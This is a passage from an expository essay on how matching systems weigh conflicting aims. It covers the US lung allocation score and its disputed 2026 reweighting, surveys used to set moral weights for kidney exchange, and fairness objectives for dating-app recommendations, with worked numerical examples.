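Duan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Matching Decisions via Matrix Completion under Dependent Missingness*, add a way to calculate how confident a designer can be that a new matching would beat the old one. Their method assumes that past matchings were random. This may be roughly true in hospital emergency departments, where patients often see whichever doctor is free, but it is clearly false on a dating app. They tested the method on real assignments of baseball umpires to games and predicted that a new matching would make umpiring more accurate,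 but no league has tried it.

A platform could create some of the missing randomness itself. Kawamura and colleagues suggest showing a small share of users random pairs, chosen from those that could plausibly work. One random profile makes very little difference to someone who sees 25 a day. A random liver offer could lead to a patient's death, so a transplant service has to learn from chance differences that its rules already produce, such as when two kidneys from the same donor go to different patients.

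## Setting weights when aims conflict

Even with perfect predictions of how long each patient would live with and without a given organ, a transplant service would have to decide how much extra risk one patient should bear so that another can gain more years. It would also have to decide how many life-years to give up so that hard-to-match patients get a fair chance. A dating app with perfect predictions would still have to decide whose matches to increase, because showing one user more often means showing another less.

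### Weighted sums, constraints and strict orders

Designers can combine conflicting aims in three main ways. A weighted sum gives each option points for every aim and adds them up. A hard constraint sets a condition the result must meet while the system pursues another aim. A strict order ranks options by the most important aim and uses the next one only to break ties.

Suppose a heart becomes available from a donor with blood group O, which patients of any blood group can accept.

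| | Risk of dying within three months without a transplant | Years gained from this heart | Blood group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa | 60% | 3 | A |
| Hugo | 50% | 9 | A |
| Nina | 20% | 7 | O |

A strict order of priorities that puts urgency first gives the heart to Rosa. A weighted sum might give one point for each year gained, one for every 10 percentage points of risk, and two for having blood group O. Hugo then gets the heart with 14 points, against 11 for Nina and 9 for Rosa. A rule that maximises years gained, but reserves group O hearts for group O patients whenever any are waiting, gives it to Nina.

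The weighted sum sets an exchange rate, in this case one year of life for 10 points of risk. If the bonus for blood group O were more than five points, Nina would get the heart. A strict order has no exchange rate, so Rosa would get the heart even if Hugo's risk were 59 percent and he stood to gain 30 years. Designers can soften this by sorting patients into broad bands of urgency and letting years gained decide within each band, but then doctors have a reason to move patients into a more urgent band, as with American heart patients. A constraint allows no trade-offs until the system meets it, and after that the aim behind it has no influence.

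Most real systems mix these forms. The British liver scheme puts super-urgent patients first and ranks most of the others by score. New York's school recommender spreads its recommendations as widely as possible without letting acceptance rates fall below a set minimum.

A weighted sum also can't select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a designer must choose among three policies for two groups of patients. The first gives the groups 10 and 0 points of benefit, the second gives them 0 and 10, and the third gives them 4 each. If the weights on the two groups add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, and at least one of the extreme policies scores 5 or more. A constraint that each group must get at least 3 points would select the compromise. But a service that allocates thousands of organs could also alternate between the two extremes, which would give each group 5 points on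 average.

Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, uses this kind of mixing to solve a problem with sharing organs between regions. Suppose North could do 80 transplants a year with its own donors and South could do 40. If they pool their organs, they waste fewer and can do 140 in total. But if South has more patients, a rule that treats all patients equally might give North only 60, and North would be better off leaving. Okada adds the constraint that no region may do worse than it would alone, and shows how to adjust patients' priorities until the pool meets it, or comes as close as one likes.

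Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across eight European countries, faces this problem. Belgium has about 30 deceased donors a year per million people and Germany about 10, and Belgian law requires a reasonable balance between organ exports and imports. Under such a constraint, two equally ill patients can have different priority because they live on different sides of a border.

### The American lung score

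The United States has used a weighted sum to allocate donor lungs since March 2023, in a system called "continuous distribution". Each patient gets a composite allocation score out of 100 for each offer. The table shows the weights from HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, before and after a change in 2026.

| What earns points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
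| Low expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| High expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being hard to match because of blood group, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being easy to get the lungs to | 10 | 15 |

The early results were good. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* compares the first year with the period before it. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 for every 100 patient-years of waiting, and the number of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant fell 29 percent, from 24 to 17. That fall is what the designers had hoped for, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of other changes, such as a larger supply of usable lungs.

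Some patients still did badly after the launch. The network had to revise the points for blood group within seven months, and when its lung committee reviewed the first two years, about 14.5 percent of lungs from O donors were still going to patients with other blood groups. According to the minutes from OPTN (2025), patients in one diagnosis group (mainly people with high blood pressure in the lungs) were more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant, even when doctors obtained extra points for them. The committee took this as a sign that the score might not measure their urgency properly. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that access seems to have improved for short patients and women but remains unequal for patients with blood group O or many antibodies.

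The 2026 change was a response to the rise in out-of-sequence lung placements. HRSA wanted lungs to travel shorter distances so they would be easier to place. The change moved only five points, but it can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose Uma earns 80 percent of the available points for urgency and 20 percent of those for distance, while Vic earns 50 percent for urgency and 80 percent for distance. They are otherwise equal. Uma led 22 points to 20.5 under the old weights, but Vic leads 23.8 to 21.9 under the new ones.

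The lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The board approved it anyway in November 2025, as an emergency action in response to an HRSA directive (OPTN, 2026). In a letter the following February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked why the board had overridden its own experts. They said that skipping the list was largely no longer a problem for lungs, and that the committee's modelling predicted more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among hard-to-match patients.

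The new weights were already in force when the public comment period closed in July 2026. In its comment, the American Society of Transplantation supported the goal of reducing out-of-sequence placements but noted that HRSA had given little information on how far the 2023 score had caused them. HRSA says the new weights won't eliminate the problem. Nobody can say whether shorter journeys were worth the points taken from sicker patients until the network publishes data on deaths under these weights.

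The network had planned similar scores for hearts, kidneys, livers, pancreases and intestines, but that work has been on hold since July 2025, when HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced the pause. The following month, HRSA (2025) asked for a plan to prevent the same problem in the next organ, giving hearts as an example. Zilberstein and colleagues report that the network had still not settled the weights for hearts as of early 2026.

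### Asking people how much each factor matters

To help set the lung weights, the network surveyed surgeons, patients, donor families and others. It used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two factors at a time. If someone says that urgency matters as much as survival after a transplant and three times as much as distance, their weights for urgency, survival and distance are in the ratio 3 to 3 to 1, or about 43, 43 and 14 percent. The network then combined everyone's answers.

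Anagnostides and colleagues object that people have reasons to answer strategically. Staff at a small rural hospital gain if organs can travel further, which works against staff at a big urban one. Patients gain by exaggerating the importance of whatever would move them up the list. In a preliminary survey about hearts, respondents gave a weight of 13.9 percent to having been a living donor. Favoring past donors wouldn't help current patients as a group live longer, although it might encourage more people to donate.

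The method also requires people to compare two factors with everything else equal, which is hard to imagine when the factors tend to occur together. The number of comparisons grows quickly as factors are added. The original lung score had nine separate factors, which makes 36 pairs.

Anagnostides and colleagues' deepest objection is that the survey asks about means when it should ask about ends. A weight doesn't show how much influence a factor will have. Suppose the patients near the top of a list differ by at most 3 points on urgency but by up to 10 on distance. Distance will then decide most offers, even if every respondent said that urgency mattered more. Similarly, in the British liver scheme, survival after a transplant was half of the formula but had little effect on the ranking. Anagnostides and colleagues would ask people what they want the system to achieve, such as more life-years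 or more equal access, and have a computer find the rule that best achieves it. Zilberstein and colleagues add that the best rule may not be a fixed weighted sum, since such a sum can't account for how well a particular donor and patient match.

There is still a good case for the method. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a survey leaves a public record of what people said, unlike a private discussion among doctors. Most people can also compare two factors more easily than they can judge a table of simulated death rates. For lungs, as well as using the survey, the committee worked with researchers at MIT who simulated how different weights would affect deaths, travel and access, so it had evidence about outcomes before it settled on the weights.

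Strategic answers aren't unique to this method either. Anagnostides and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that with three or more options, any voting rule that lets every option win and isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward a dishonest vote. This applies to expert committees as much as to surveys. Designers can still reduce the damage. If ten people each propose a weight and the network takes the average, someone who wants 30 can say 100 and raise the result by 7 points. If it takes the median, exaggerating doesn't help, at least when people are choosing a single weight and each prefers results closer to their own ideal.

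It also isn't always clear what counts as an end. Many people may think a living donor who later needs a heart has earned some priority, whatever that does to total life-years. They would see the 13.9 percent as serving an end of its own, not as a mistaken means to more life-years, and programming a computer to maximise life-years would overrule them.

### Learning moral weights from the public

A kidney exchange can often arrange the largest possible number of swaps in several ways, each leaving out different patients, so the algorithm needs a way to choose between them. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from the public how to make this choice.

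The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about patients should count. They then described eight imaginary patients to 289 other people. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. For every pair of patients, participants chose who should get a kidney. They chose the 30-year-old who drank rarely and was otherwise healthy in 94 percent of the comparisons involving that patient, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission in about 6 percent.

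The researchers turned these choices into a weight for each type of patient with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that people choose A over B = weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

If A has a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, people would be expected to choose A over B three quarters of the time. In simulated exchanges, the algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the weights only to break ties, so the public's judgements could change who got a kidney but not how many people did. Patients of the favoured types received kidneys more often than under an algorithm that ignored type, and other patients received them less often. The exact weights made little difference as long as the types stayed in the same order.

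That last result is reassuring, because surveys measure the order of weights more reliably than their exact values. But it depends on ranking the aims in a strict order of priority. If the weights were combined with urgency and distance in a composite score, their size would matter.

Later work raised doubts about whether people's answers are settled enough to use. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned participants in ten sessions over two weeks, repeating the same questions about who should get a kidney. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Averaging over many people removes much of this noise, but it can't show whether people would endorse their answers on reflection.

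Anagnostides and colleagues argue that people who choose between two patients also learn nothing about what a rule will do over many years. Someone who prefers a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old in a single case might be unhappy with a system in which 70-year-olds almost never get a kidney. The survey also produced a penalty for heavy drinking. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee would want to set the size of such a penalty, and that people would object fiercely to any figure. With a survey, officials don't have to choose the figure themselves, but they still have to decide whether to use it.

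### Fairness between users of a dating app

The designers of a dating app face similar choices. Suppose an app can show two users, Petra and Quinn, to other people a total of ten times. Petra has a 50 percent chance of a match each time the app shows her, and Quinn has a 10 percent chance. The app could maximise the expected total number of matches, the expected number of users who get at least one match, or Nash welfare, which is the product of the two users' expected matches.

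| What the app maximises | Places for Petra and Quinn | Expected matches for each | Chance of at least one match for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total matches | 10 and 0 | 5.0 and 0 | 99.9% and 0% |
| People with at least one match | 4 and 6 | 2.0 and 0.6 | 94% and 47% |
| Nash welfare | 5 and 5 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 97% and 41% |

Petra does best when the app maximises total matches, which leaves Quinn with nothing. Nash welfare rules this out, because a product is zero if either number is zero. The second objective helps Quinn even more here, since Petra will almost certainly get a match from her first few places. But it can also disadvantage unpopular users. If Quinn's chance were only 1 percent, the second objective would give Petra six places and Quinn four, because a place given to Quinn would rarely produce a match. Nash welfare would still give them five each. Its division doesn't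 depend on how popular each user is overall, since halving all of Quinn's chances halves the product for every division and leaves the best one unchanged.

*Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2024) defines fairness as the absence of envy. One user envies another if taking the other's places in people's lists would give them more matches on average. Suppose a woman always looks at the first man on her list but looks at the second only half the time. If she looks at them, man A is certain to match with her and man B has a 90 percent chance. Always listing A first produces 1.45 matches on average, but B gets 0.45 when he would get 0.9 in A's place. Alternating the order lowers the total only to 1.425, and neither man envies the other. Maximising the total makes A twice as visible as B for less than 2 percent more matches.

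In their simulations, maximising total matches produced a lot of envy when some users were much more popular than others. Maximising Nash welfare separately for each side almost eliminated envy and usually produced a competitive number of matches. The pattern was similar with data on 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform, although the researchers had picked users who interacted with each other unusually often. Their method becomes impractical as an app grows, because it has to set 16 million numbers for a market with 200 people on each side and 2 trillion for one with 10,000 on each side.

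The designer still has to decide how to weigh men against women. Every match between a man and a woman adds one to each side's total, so the totals are always equal, but the number of people with at least one match can differ between the sides. CoupLink's cap was designed to raise the number of women with at least one date, and in simulation it did so but left men worse off. The company could have counted men instead, or both. Counting women may be sensible if popular women are the ones with more dates than they can use, but even with better predictions, the company would still have had to choose who should benefit.

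### Who should decide

Experts are the best judges of what a rule will do. The lung committee knew which patients would lose points and what its modelling predicted for them. A board that overrides such advice should have to explain why. But no one learns from medical training how many life-years equal access is worth, and their employers' interests may affect experts' views.

Patients know things that experts can miss, such as what a long wait does to a family or a career. A British patient group saw the problem with the liver score's five-year cap three years before the scheme began. But the patients who take part in a consultation may not represent the rest, and someone whose doctor never referred her for a transplant is unlikely to take part. The wider public also has a claim to be consulted, since anyone might need an organ or donate one. Members of the public are less likely to favour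 one group of patients out of self-interest, although most know little about the choices involved.

The longest test of public participation is the reform of American kidney allocation, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). The old system relied heavily on how long a patient had been on the waiting list, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because they often joined the list long after starting dialysis. Work on a replacement began in the early 2000s. An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add, moving many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and doctors objected at public meetings, and federal officials later warned that another proposal, to match kidneys to patients by age, might be illegal discrimination.

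The system that finally began in December 2014 was a compromise. It offers the best 20 percent of kidneys first to the 20 percent of adults expected to live longest after a transplant, and relies much more on waiting time for the rest. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the book that participation can reveal flaws the developers hadn't anticipated and make the result more legitimate, but also that a far worse system stayed in place for the decade the process took. That delay has to be weighed against the benefits. Suppose a rule drafted by experts would save 50 more lives a year than the old one, and consultation would raise that to 60. If consultation takes two years, 100 people die who would have lived under the draft, and the improved rule must be in place for ten years to make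 up for those deaths. If consultation takes ten years, making up for the delay takes fifty. The case for a long consultation is much stronger if the draft has a serious flaw, or if people would refuse to donate under a system they thought unfair.

With the lung change, the board went to the other extreme by voting first and asking the public afterwards. This saved time, but patients could comment only on a rule that already applied to them. A network can choose between these two approaches separately for each change. Counting kidney patients' waiting time from the start of dialysis didn't depend on settling the argument about age and life-years, so officials could have made that change years earlier.

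The operator of a dating app almost always decides alone. That is easier to defend than deciding alone how to allocate donated livers, because users can leave and the stakes are lower. But users can't respond to a choice they don't know about. A man on CoupLink can't tell whether he got no dates because nobody liked him or because the software wasn't showing him the women most likely to like him. An operator could at least publish which of these objectives it uses and how each group of users fares under it.
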